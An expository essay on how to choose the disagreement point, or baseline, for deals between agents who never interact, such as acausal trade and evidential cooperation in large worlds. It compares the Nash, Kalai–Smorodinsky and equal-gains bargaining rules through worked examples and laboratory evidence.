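# Choosing the disagreement point for deals between agents who never interact

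## What a disagreement point is, and why agents who never meet lack one

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the outcome two parties get if they make no deal. If a union and an employer cannot settle, it may be a strike. If a buyer and a seller cannot agree on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods. The disagreement point, also called the baseline, matters for dividing the benefits of a deal because most rules for sharing gains measure them from that point.

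Some decision theorists hold that two agents with no causal contact can still make a deal, called acausal trade. Each does something for the other, because each agent's choice is evidence about the other's or because each can predict the other. They cannot signal, haggle or enforce anything. Neither would notice a failure to agree, so it is unclear what their disagreement point is. The candidates lead to different divisions of the gains, and some give an agent more because it can do damage.

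### The bargaining problem

The formal theory goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which asks how much each of two people should expect to gain when they can help each other in more than one way. Nash represented every possible arrangement as a pair of utilities, numbers that track how much each person prefers it. The pairs that the two people can bring about together make up the feasible set. Nash assumed that this set has no dents, because the two people can choose between any two possible arrangements by lottery, and the expected utilities of such lotteries fill in the line between the two points. The outer edge of the set, where neither person can do better unless the other does worse, is the Pareto frontier.

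The disagreement point is the outcome in which the two agents do not cooperate. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey of the field, defines a bargaining problem as only the feasible set and this point, so two negotiations that share both get the same solution, however much they differ otherwise. Anything that matters about having no deal therefore has to be represented in the disagreement point.

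Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Bill values his things at 12, and Jack values his at 6. The disagreement point is (12, 6), because each man keeps his own things if they don't trade. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat, which leaves Bill with 24 and Jack with 11.

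In this example, the disagreement point sets the least each party will accept. Proposing a trade that left Jack with 5 would be pointless, because he can refuse it and keep 6. Kıbrıs notes that an agreement requires everyone's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement alone.

The disagreement point is also the zero from which we measure Bill's and Jack's gains. Utilities have no natural zero, since adding 100 to the utility Jack gets from every outcome gives numbers that describe exactly the same preferences. We therefore can't say how much Jack has gained until we choose a starting point. Nash gave the no-cooperation outcome the value zero for both men. His solution is the trade that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. In that trade Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60.

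Economists have sometimes confused the floor, the least a bargainer will accept, with the zero from which gains are measured. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to using what each side could get elsewhere as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. They analysed the bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves and concluded that an outside option is only a floor, which changes the deal only when a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

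### Deals without contact

Suppose two computers in sealed rooms run the same program, and each must either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 6. If both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other computer does, each gets 1 more by defecting, so an agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect. But identical programs with identical inputs return identical outputs, so the only possible outcomes are 6 each or 4 each.

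An agent who follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, which here means cooperating. The two agents need not be identical. If the other matches one's choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is, then cooperating has an expected payoff of 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*) and defecting 4*q* + 7(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds two thirds. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what its decision procedure should output wherever that procedure runs, also leads to cooperation, as do some variants of causal decision theory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality.

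An agent might try to cheat by letting the other side commit and then defecting at the last moment. The usual reply, given in *Acausal trade*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, is that a good enough predictor would foresee the defection and decline the deal. On this account, the two agents need not be similar, but each must be able to work out, at least roughly, that the other might exist, what it wants and how it will choose. Suppose one agent values time and the other values space, and each may find itself in surroundings rich in what only the other values. Each does better overall if both are disposed to serve the other's goal wherever doing so takes little away from their own.

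Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on similarity between agents, without requiring prediction. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea. If the universe is very large, it probably contains distant civilisations whose members reason much as people here do but value different things. Someone who takes those strangers' values into account gets evidence that the strangers are doing the same in return, and if each side cares about what happens in the other's region, both benefit.

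An example from Treutlein shows where such gains come from. Alice has 10 units of resources, and Bob, whom she can't reach, has 5. Alice's utility rises in proportion to what anyone anywhere spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns within each region, so the first units spent on them in Alice's region raise his utility a lot. If each agent spends everything on its own goals, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.2. If each spends roughly 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.8.

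Treutlein treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on having similar decision processes instead of simulating each other. He sees no principled line between ECL and trade by simulation, though he thinks that humans might manage ECL, while trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents may well be correlated much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would weaken the case for acting on ECL, because agents with the same values have nothing to trade. The question of baselines arises only if agents with different values are still correlated enough to trade.

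### No negotiation, no breakdown

The example of the two identical programs hides the baseline problem. Because the programs are in the same position, they get equal payoffs whatever they do, so they only need to check that 6 is better than 4. Agents in different positions also need a way to decide how much each one gets.

Ordinary bargainers can look at what happens when talks fail. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, give the simplest case, a buyer and a seller in a bazaar. If they cannot agree, the buyer goes to the next shop, and the disagreement payoffs are whatever the two can get from other people. Esteban and Sákovics regard this case as the exception. Where the parties go on dealing with each other, as neighbouring countries must, disagreement starts a further contest with its own costs and winner. In their example, two siblings dispute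 an inheritance of ten euros and lose seven to the fight, leaving one sibling with two euros and the other with one. This disagreement point is harder to work out than the one in the bazaar, but it is still a fact about the siblings' situation, and Esteban and Sákovics insist that the modeller isn't free to choose it.

Even then, the right baseline depends on how the talks work. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two versions of a game of alternating offers. The bargainers hurry in the first because they lose by delaying, and in the second because the negotiation might collapse. Both games lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided that one picks the proper disagreement point for each. Roughly, that point is the state the bargainers are in while they stall in the first game, and the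 state they end up in after a collapse in the second. Binmore (1988) goes further in *Social Contract II*, claiming that the bargaining problem is indeterminate without a negotiation procedure as context.

Acausal traders have no procedure for making or refusing offers, and neither agent ever sees the other carry on without a deal. Each has to answer alone the counterfactual question of what would happen if they didn't agree. Treutlein points out that in ECL an agent only picks a compromise action, based on a joint belief about what everyone will do. No actual bargaining takes place, so "it is unclear what the relevant notion of non-compromise outcome should be." He adds that the problem isn't specific to his bargaining model, since any account of ECL has to describe what agents do by default.

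The counterfactual is also ambiguous. An agent imagining that there is no deal could imagine that the other agent never thought about distant strangers and pursued its own projects, or that it considered the deal and rejected the terms as poor. The other agent could act quite differently in these two cases. Simulating a negotiation doesn't help much either, because the agents would first have to agree on the rules of the negotiation they are both imagining, which raises the same problem again.

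The agents have to reach the same answer, not just defensible ones. Any point on the Pareto frontier is the result of maximising some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and Treutlein shows that if the frontiers are smooth and the agents use different weights, the outcome is wasteful. Suppose one agent stops where giving up 1 more unit would bring the other 2, and the second stops where giving up 1 more would bring the first 1. If the first now gives up 1 and the second gives up 1.5, both end up half a unit better off. Two agents who start from different baselines will in general aim at different points on the frontier and miss such gains, with no later round in which to collect them.

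Oesterheld suggested a compromise with no baseline, in which every participant maximises the sum of everyone's utilities after rescaling them to a common spread. In Treutlein's counterexample, the first of two players can give up 1 of her own utility to raise the second's by 3, while the second has nothing comparable to offer in return. The rescaled sum is highest when the first player makes the sacrifice, so she ends at −1 when she could have had 0 by ignoring the scheme. Treutlein concludes that a compromise must leave every participant better off, which requires a baseline, at least as a floor. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen 2007) studies bargaining problems with no disagreement outcome, using axioms that fix the solution and a reference point together. Two agents who both accepted the axioms would agree on the reference point, but it would come from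 the axioms rather than from a forecast of what either would do alone, so neither would have an obvious reason to treat it as a floor.

### Ada and Ben

We can compare the candidates with a small example. Ada and Ben live in separate regions that never interact, and each acts only in their own. Each cares about what happens in both regions, and their utilities are additively separable, meaning that each agent's payoff is the sum of a contribution from Ada's action and one from Ben's. Either agent can choose Own, which gives the actor 4 and the other 0, or Share, which gives each of them 3. Only Ben can also choose Harm, which gives him 3 and Ada −6. The table lists Ada's payoff first.

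| | Ben: Own | Ben: Share | Ben: Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: Own | 4, 4 | 7, 3 | −2, 3 |
| Ada: Share | 3, 7 | 6, 6 | −3, 6 |

Without the last column, this is the prisoner's dilemma of the two programs. If both share, the total is 12, the most they can produce. The example also assumes that they can transfer value one for one by favoring one agent's goals more or less, so any split of the 12 is possible. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it will rarely hold in real cases because there is no fixed exchange rate between Ada's utility and Ben's.

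Ben never has a reason to choose Harm for its own sake, since Own gives him 1 more whatever Ada does. Nash's 1950 paper excluded such moves by covering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) drops this restriction and extends the theory to situations where threats can play a role.

There are four candidate baselines. The stand-alone baseline is the outcome when each agent pursues its own values without a deal, which here is Own against Own, with payoffs (4, 4). The worst-case baseline gives each agent its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. This is −2 for Ada, because Ben could choose Harm, and 4 for Ben. A baseline averaged over a prior uses a weighted average of what such agents might do instead of a single guess about the fallback, so the payoffs depend on the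 weights. The threat point is the outcome when each agent picks its no-deal action to improve its share of the deal. Harm lowers Ben's payoff by 1 and Ada's by 6, so the threat point is (−2, 3).

An even split of the 12 gives Ada and Ben each more than they would get at any of the three disagreement points with definite numbers. How much each gains depends on which point is used. Measured from (4, 4), Ada and Ben each gain 2. Measured from (−2, 3), Ada gains 8 and Ben gains 3, so Ben can complain that she is getting most of the benefit.

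## How the baseline changes who gets what

Whether Ben's complaint has any force depends on the rule for sharing gains. The three best-known rules differ in how they compare one agent's gain with the other's.

### Three rules for sharing a gain

Nash's solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains. The equal-gains solution, which economists also call egalitarian, is the outcome on the Pareto frontier where both agents gain the same number of units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible gains. An agent's best possible gain is the most it could gain from any deal that doesn't push the other below its baseline. If Ada could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 5, Ada gains twice as much as Ben.

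Only the equal-gains rule needs a common unit. Doubling all of Ben's utility numbers wouldn't change his preferences. It would double every product of gains, so the same outcome would still have the largest product, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions wouldn't change either. But under the equal-gains rule Ben would get a worse deal, because what used to count as a gain of 1 would now count as a gain of 2. Treutlein therefore thinks that splitting gains equally makes sense only where agents share a currency that is worth the same to both, which agents in ECL generally lack.

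Treutlein also thinks Nash's solution suits ECL better than Kalai–Smorodinsky. Suppose two of three agents have the same utility function, and cooperation produces 1 extra unit to divide between their shared goal and the third agent's goal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each goal half, as if the pair were a single agent, which seems wrong to him. Nash's solution gives the shared goal two thirds, because its gain enters the product of gains twice. He adds that Nash's solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Simple axioms support it and economists have already found it, so other reasoners may well find it too. As he says, this is a judgement about psychology. The Schelling point also helps only agents who agree on the baseline.

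### When value moves one for one

Suppose the two agents can divide a fixed total *S* in any way, so that the Pareto frontier is the line *x* + *y* = *S*. Let the baseline be (*d*₁, *d*₂). However they divide the total, their gains add up to *S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂. The equal-gains rule gives each agent half of that. So does Nash's solution, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So does Kalai–Smorodinsky, because each agent's best possible gain is the whole surplus, and equal fractions of the same amount are equal. Under all three rules, the first agent gets

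*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

and the second gets (*S* − *d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

The baseline affects the split only through the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂, so raising both fallbacks by the same amount leaves the split unchanged. Each unit of difference moves half a unit from the agent with the lower fallback to the other. For Ada and Ben, *S* is 12. With the stand-alone baseline (4, 4), their fallbacks are equal, so each gets 6. With the worst-case baseline (−2, 4), Ada gets (12 − 2 − 4)/2 = 3 and Ben gets 9.

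Ada and Ben can produce the same total in both calculations, and Ben doesn't harm her in either. She loses 3 because her fallback is 6 lower. She also ends up with less than the 4 she would have if both chose Own, although her gain under the rule is 5, measured from −2. If Ada reasons from (4, 4) and Ben from (−2, 4), she expects 6 and he expects 9, which add up to 3 more than they can produce together.

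### When it doesn't

The one-for-one assumption often exaggerates the baseline's effect. Without that assumption, Ada and Ben have only the actions in their table and lotteries over them. The Pareto frontier then consists of two straight edges, one from (7, 3) to (6, 6) and one from (6, 6) to (3, 7). Along the second edge, Ada always shares while Ben shifts from Share towards Own, and Ada loses 3 for each unit Ben gains. Along the first edge, the roles are reversed.

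From (4, 4), all three rules still lead to (6, 6). From (−2, 4), they come apart.

Nash's solution gives Ada 5 and Ben about 6.33. On the edge from (6, 6) to (3, 7), Ada's payoff is *x* = 24 − 3*y*, so the product of gains is (*x* + 2)(*y* − 4) = (26 − 3*y*)(*y* − 4). This is largest at *y* = 38/6, where it is about 16.33, slightly more than the 16 at (6, 6). Ben can produce these payoffs by sharing with probability two thirds.

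The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction *f* of their best possible gains. Ben must get at least 4, and on the edge from (6, 6) to (7, 3) he gets exactly 4 when Ada gets 6.67, so her best possible gain is 8.67. Ben can get at most 7, a gain of 3. The outcome is therefore *x* = −2 + 8.67*f* and *y* = 4 + 3*f*. Substituting these into *x* = 24 − 3*y* gives *f* ≈ 0.79 and payoffs of about (4.87, 6.38).

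Equal gains are impossible on this frontier. Even at (3, 7), the end that is best for Ben, Ada gains 5 and he gains 3. The closest substitute is to make the smaller gain as large as possible, which leads to (3, 7). At that point, Ada shares and Ben chooses Own, so all she gets from the deal is that he doesn't harm her.

| Rule and frontier | From (4, 4) | From (−2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| All three, any split of 12 | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
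| Nash, no transfers | 6, 6 | 5, 6.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, no transfers | 6, 6 | 4.87, 6.38 |
| Equal gains (or nearest), no transfers | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |

The lower baseline reduces Ada's payoff by 3 when transfers are possible, but by only about 1 under Nash's solution when they aren't. Giving Ben more than 6 takes a lot from Ada on this frontier, and Nash's solution accounts for her loss because it maximizes the product of gains. With Ben's fallback at 4, Nash's solution stays at (6, 6) until Ada's fallback drops below 0. It also stays there if the baseline is the threat point (−2, 3), which would give Ben 8.5 if transfers were possible. The baseline therefore matters most for agents who can easily shift value between them, and it may not matter at all where the frontier has a sharp corner.

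### A high fallback for oneself, a low one for the other

In these examples a worse fallback never helps Ada. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, showed more generally that the best-known solutions give an agent more if that agent's disagreement payoff rises while everything else stays the same. Bossert, an economist who built on this work, states the condition a little more weakly, requiring only that the agent not lose, and lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions among those Thomson examined.

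When two agents are on a Pareto frontier, one can gain only if the other loses, so each wants a high fallback for itself and a low one for the other. If value can be transferred between them one for one, Ben gains as much from lowering Ada's fallback by 1 as from raising his own by 1. He would accept a fallback 1 unit worse if it lowered hers by more than 1, which is why harmful threats can benefit the agent who makes them.

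With three or more agents, as in ECL, improving one agent's fallback may also benefit someone else. Thomson also tested whether the agent whose fallback improves is the only one to gain, and found that the solutions do not generally meet this stronger condition. The equal-gains solution does meet it, because a higher fallback for one agent reduces the gain that everybody receives, so all the others lose. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) makes this an axiom, requiring that each agent's payoff fall strictly whenever another's fallback rises, and combines it with other axioms to single out the weighted versions of the equal-gains rule.

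Another axiom from that paper, useful for agents who can't communicate, requires that moving the disagreement point straight towards the solution leave the solution unchanged. Nash's solution also has this property, because such a move shrinks both gains by the same proportion. Two agents can therefore disagree about how bad no deal would be and still aim at the same outcome, provided their baselines lie on the same line to it. For Ada and Ben, (4, 4) and (2, 2) lead to the same deal, but (4, 4) and (−2, 4) may not.

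### How people respond to fallbacks

Laboratory bargainers respond to their fallbacks in the direction the theory predicts, but more weakly. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain over a sum of money against changing opponents. The experimenters drew unequal fallbacks at random and told both players what they were. According to the split formula, an extra unit of a player's own fallback should raise that player's payoff by half a unit, and an extra unit of the opponent's should lower it by half a unit. Subjects responded about half as much. Risk aversion could not explain the gap, but a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs could.

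The size of the gap depended on the procedure. Some pairs played the Nash demand game, in which both players name an amount simultaneously. If the two amounts fit within the total, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise each gets their fallback. Other pairs exchanged proposals freely until time ran out. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) puts the response in the earlier experiment at roughly 40% of the predicted level in the demand game and 60% in free bargaining. It also computes a response of roughly three quarters of the predicted level from an experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull, whose version of the demand game let players add a second, lower demand.

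In the 2017 experiment, 176 subjects earned their fallbacks before bargaining in pairs over £10. Each spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and their fallback was 15 pence per string. The experimenters gave one member of each pair shorter strings, so that about a quarter of the pairs included someone whose fallback was more than half the £10 and who would therefore lose money by agreeing to an equal split.

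Agreements responded much more to the fallbacks when someone's fallback exceeded half. When nobody's did, agreements responded only 25% as much as predicted in the demand game and 68% as much in free bargaining. When someone's did, they responded 72% and 87% as much, and the 87% was statistically indistinguishable from a full response. In the demand game, 54% of agreements were equal splits when an equal split cost nobody money, against 5% when it did. Anbarci and Feltovich think that people use 50–50 as a focal point and turn to the fallbacks when it becomes unattractive. They leave open whether its appeal comes from fairness or from the need to coordinate. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that, after more than fifty years of experiments, the field still has no consensus between strategic and fairness explanations.

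The demand game is closer than free bargaining to a deal without contact, since each player commits without hearing from the other. The baseline had the least influence in this game, and 62% of pairs reached a deal, against 80% in free bargaining. But this is weak evidence that acausal traders who think like people would mostly ignore the baseline and split evenly. The subjects were dividing pounds, so both could see what half was, while agents with different values have no common unit to halve. The experimenters also told the subjects their fallbacks, which acausal traders would have to work out for themselves.

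### Adding up utilities instead

Oesterheld's rescaled sum of utilities needs no baseline, which is convenient because the choice of baseline is so contentious. Treutlein reports an argument for such rescaling from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who treat each utility function as a vote on what the group should do. Under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance about the options, giving all the functions the same variance makes every voter equally likely to change the result.

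Treutlein's counterexample, in which the scheme leaves the first player worse off than no deal, doesn't depend on the rescaling. Both players' utilities have the same spread across the four possible outcomes, so the scheme picks the outcome with the highest total utility, which requires her to make a sacrifice. One possible defence is that agents should judge the scheme before they know much about their own situation, when they might be on either side of the sacrifice. Treutlein answers that agents always have some beliefs, however weak, and that a rational agent won't join if those beliefs lead it to expect a loss.

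Rescaling also doesn't remove the problem of deciding what would happen without a deal, because we still have to choose the outcomes over which to measure the spread. Without the Harm option, Ada's and Ben's payoffs over the four remaining outcomes have the same spread. A unit then counts equally for each of them, so every split of the 12 has the same sum and the rule doesn't select one. If we include Harm and treat all six outcomes in the table as equally likely, the standard deviation is about 3.8 for Ada's payoffs and 1.6 for Ben's. After rescaling, a unit for Ben counts about 2.4 times as much as a unit for Ada, so the sum is largest when Ben gets as much of the 12 as possible. Ben therefore gains from having the Harm option even though he never uses it, just as he does when the baseline includes it.

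Stuart Armstrong describes another problem in *Gains from trade* (2013). He imagines a republic that rules a galaxy meeting a slug that owns at most one leaf. If we put their utilities on a common scale without considering what each controls, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production will go to the slug. Armstrong points out that the republic wouldn't accept this. A baseline that works as a floor prevents it, because the slug has only a leaf to offer and the republic will never give up more than a leaf is worth to it.

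Armstrong's own remedy keeps the baseline but uses it to set each agent's utility scale, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the outcome the agent would get if it controlled all of the other's decisions. Both agents then maximise the sum of their utilities. Controlling the slug would bring the republic one leaf at most, so the republic's whole scale from 0 to 1 covers only the tiny value of that leaf, while the slug's covers the value of a galaxy. The republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum, as Armstrong thinks they should given the difference in power. He criticises Nash's solution for ignoring power, since it would be the same even if one of the agents controlled nothing.

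This rule uses the baseline as the zero point for scaling, but an agent can end up below it. The rule accepts an outcome of (½, −¼) if no other outcome has a higher sum, even though one agent loses. Armstrong defends this on the grounds that an agent who doesn't know whom it will meet is about as likely to be on the winning side of such a deal as on the losing side, so it gains an eighth on average.

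Readers of the post found cases where the rule gives bad results. Suppose Alice and Carol both value resources in direct proportion to the amount, and Alice owns slightly more. Alice then has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol than Carol has from controlling her, so each unit of resources counts for more on Alice's scale, and she gets everything. Because the result would reverse if Carol owned slightly more, Alice would refuse a gift that made both of them richer but left Carol just ahead. Armstrong accepted the calculation and pointed out that any rule that maximises a sum will tend to pick extremes when payoffs lie on a straight line. He also conceded that agents with a better idea of whom they face could look for the rule that favours them. That seriously weakens the appeal to ignorance, because an agent usually knows something about how its own resources compare with those of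 others.

### The zero in the supply-and-demand argument

There is also an argument that supply and demand should lead acausal trade to Nash's solution. Suppose that a unit of Ada's utility has a price in units of Ben's. At that price, a satisfactory trade must make Ada's gain worth as much as Ben's, and no other feasible trade may have a higher total value, since otherwise one of them would want to trade more.

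Only Nash's solution meets both conditions. If the books balance for a trade with gains *x* and *y*, the price of Ada's unit is *y*/*x*. At that price the trade is worth 2*y*, and another trade with gains *x*′ and *y*′ is worth (*y*/*x*)*x*′ + *y*′. If no other trade is worth more than the original, then *x*′/*x* + *y*′/*y* is at most 2. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so *x*′*y*′ is at most *xy*, and the original trade has the largest product of gains. The reverse also holds. If a trade worth more than 2*y* existed, moving a little way towards it would increase the product, so the original trade couldn't have been Nash's solution.

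The proof is sound, but it doesn't settle which baseline the gains *x* and *y* are measured from. On the frontier without transfers, (6, 6) meets both conditions when we measure from (4, 4), since each agent gains 2 and the price is 1. The outcome (5, 6.33) meets them when we measure from (−2, 4), since Ada gains 7, Ben gains 2.33, and the price is one third.

In a market for goods, the zero is what each trader brought. The closest equivalent for Ada and Ben is the stand-alone baseline, which makes the comparison with trade natural. If we start from (−2, 4) instead, 6 of the 7 units Ada gains come from Ben choosing Own instead of Harm, so she is compensating him for leaving her alone. The accounts still balance, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one zero to the other.

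## What each agent would do without the other

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong assumes a stand-alone baseline, in which "we both build purely for ourselves," and leaves open how to find it. For agents who never meet, the natural method is to ask what Ada would get without Ben and what Ben would get without Ada. But "without Ben" can be defined in several ways, which don't always give the same answer.

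### Absent, not dealing or not linked

If Ben doesn't exist, Ada chooses Own and gets 4. If he exists but takes no part in deals like this one, and Ada knows it, he pursues his own values, and she gets 4 from her own region plus whatever his ordinary behaviour brings her. If he is willing to deal but Ada's choice is no evidence about his, sharing would lower her payoff by 1 without making him more likely to share, so she chooses Own. Ben also chooses Own if he reasons the same way.

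In the original example, all of these lead to (4, 4). Ben's Own gives Ada nothing, so her payoff is the same whether he pursues his own values or isn't there. This result depends on two features of the example. The utilities are additively separable, so nothing Ben does can change which of Ada's actions is best for her, and neither agent's ordinary behavior helps or harms the other.

Suppose we drop the second feature, and Ben's Own also gives Ada 2, perhaps because he plants forests for his own enjoyment and she likes forests to exist. Her fallback is still 4 if Ben is absent, but it is 6 if he is present and doesn't deal. Ben's Own now produces 6 in total, the same as his Share, so the most the two can produce together is still 12. If they split the gain equally from (4, 4), each ends up with 6, but from (6, 4), Ada ends up with 7 and Ben with 5.

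The table applies the same calculation to other side effects, assuming that value moves one for one. The last column shows what Ada gets if Ben exists and they make no deal.

| Ben's Own gives Ada | Largest total | Ada's share, Ben absent | Ada's share, Ben not dealing | Ada with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 6.5 | 8 | 7 |

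When the side effect is worth 3, a deal based on Ben's absence gives Ada 6.5, although she would get 7 by ignoring the deal. She would in effect be compensating Ben for forests that he plants anyway. When the side effect is worth 2, she gains nothing from the deal. So if the other agent's ordinary behaviour is helpful, the payoffs in its absence don't work as a floor, and Ada has no reason to accept a deal based on them.

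When Ben's ordinary behaviour lowers Ada's payoff by 2, she does better if the baseline is (4, 4), which leaves him out, than if it is (2, 4), which includes that behaviour. Under (2, 4), part of her gain from the deal is that he stops a nuisance, and she compensates him for stopping. He isn't threatening her, since he would cause the nuisance whether or not she existed. But the philosopher David Gauthier's proviso, which forbids bettering oneself by worsening another's position, would probably favour (4, 4). In this case Ada ends up better off than with no deal under either baseline, so the requirement that everyone gain can't decide between them.

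Even if Ada's choice carries no evidence about Ben's, he might still share, for instance because he thinks his choice is linked to that of a third agent whose values happen to be close to Ada's. If Ada thinks that Ben would share half the time in this case, her fallback is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. It is 4 only if we assume that Ben also sees his choice as unlinked to anyone's and does what is best for him. Treutlein considers a model in which some agents are cooperators and the rest act independently of them, but he doubts that this is fully realistic, because a cooperator might think that the others are more likely to be uncooperative if she cooperates.

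These distinctions affect the terms of a deal more than they affect whether dealing is worthwhile. Suppose Ada gives probability *r* to Ben existing and choosing as she does, and the remaining probability to no one being there. Her expected payoff is 3 + 3*r* from Share and 4 from Own, so she should share if *r* is above one third. If the alternative is instead that Ben exists but his choice isn't linked to hers, he contributes the same amount whichever action she takes, so the threshold is still one third. Treutlein similarly shows that, in his general model, doubt about whether other agents reason in the right way has the same effect as giving less probability to agents of that type.

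### Who counts as the other

With many agents, it is also unclear how many of them to leave out when setting the disagreement point. Suppose there are 600 agents like Ada and 400 like Ben, each with the payoffs of the original example, and each caring about all thousand regions. If everyone chooses Own, Ada's goals receive 2,400 and Ben's receive 1,600. The most they can produce together is 6,000, so if we treat each set of values as one bargainer, Ada's goals get (6,000 + 2,400 − 1,600)/2 = 3,400. If we instead use what one agent would have if all the others disappeared, both kinds start from 4 and the split is 3,000 each. That baseline ignores that Ada's side controls 50% more regions. Leaving out only the agents with different values gives (2,400, 1,600) again, so it is better to do that than to leave out everyone else.

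Treutlein works through a case like this with smooth trade-offs. Three quarters of the agents have one set of values and one quarter have another. Each agent's options form a quarter circle, so an agent gives up very little when it starts helping the other side. With no deal, the two sets of values get 0.75 and 0.25. Nash's solution, weighted by how common each type is, raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. The weights come from work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wanted the result to stay the same if someone describes one type as two. If we measured from zero and weighted the types equally, both would get about 0.71, which is less than the larger group gets with no deal.

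Additive separability, the first feature of the original example, matters even more. Treutlein notes that it excludes some notable value systems, such as those based on average happiness across all regions or those with diminishing returns to some good wherever it is produced. Suppose Ada and Ben each want at least one copy of a certain book to survive somewhere. This is worth 4 to each, and a second copy adds nothing. Each can copy the book or work on a private project worth 3 to that agent. Ada copies the book and gets 4 if Ben is absent, but she does her project and gets 7 if Ben always copies the book.

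If Ada and Ben choose independently and each responds to what they expect of the other, more than one outcome is possible. Ada could copy the book while Ben works on his project, which gives (4, 7), or they could do the reverse, which gives (7, 4). There is also an equilibrium in which each copies the book with probability one quarter and both expect 4. So even a precise definition of "without the other" can leave the baseline open. The two can produce at most 11 between them, so a baseline of (4, 7) leaves nothing to gain from a deal, while a baseline of (4, 4) leaves 3 units to divide.

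### The case for the Nash equilibrium

Treutlein suggests the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as a natural baseline for ECL. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The Bayesian version covers agents who are unsure whom they are playing with. Each agent knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, and has probabilities for everyone else's. A strategy assigns an action to each type, and the agents' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every type's action has the highest expected payoff, given these probabilities and the others' strategies. An agent considering a different action keeps its beliefs about the others fixed, so the equilibrium treats its choice as no evidence about theirs and leaves out the evidential reasoning that ECL relies on.

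One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players is equally likely to have either of two types. A player can produce 3 for its own type and nothing for the other, or 2 for both. In the only equilibrium, each player produces 3 for its own type. Each then gets 3 from its own action and an average of 1.5 from the other's, since they share a type half the time, for a total of 4.5. If they each produced 2 for both types, they would get only 4, so there is no deal to make. With ten other players instead of one, everyone gets 3 + 15 = 18 in equilibrium and 2 + 20 = 22 by cooperating. When everyone cooperates, each player loses 1 from its own action and gains an average of 0.5 from each other player's, so everyone is better off if there are more than two others.

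Several of Treutlein's results support this baseline. He shows that if utilities are additively separable and payoffs depend only on agents' types, not their identities, then in equilibrium each type does whatever produces the most for its own values in its own region and ignores everyone else. The equilibrium is unique unless some type has two equally good ways of doing this. The agents therefore don't need to work out how others would react to them, or how others would expect them to react, which helps considerably when they have to reach the same answer separately.

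The other results use the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed for agents who treat their own actions as evidence. It is a joint belief about what everyone does, under which every action an agent takes has the best expected payoff conditional on taking it. The two identical programs can cooperate under such a belief. Treutlein shows that if the players' choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Bayesian Nash equilibria. So agents who reason evidentially would also end up at this baseline if their choices were independent.

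He also proves that Nash's solution, measured from this baseline, is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the baseline is what an agent expects if it doesn't do its part. The proof uses a joint belief that puts almost all the probability on everyone carrying out the deal, and the rest on cases where the others fall back to the baseline equilibrium. An agent who does something else learns that it is in one of those cases. By the definition of the baseline equilibrium, it can get at most its baseline payoff there, which is less than it gets from the deal.

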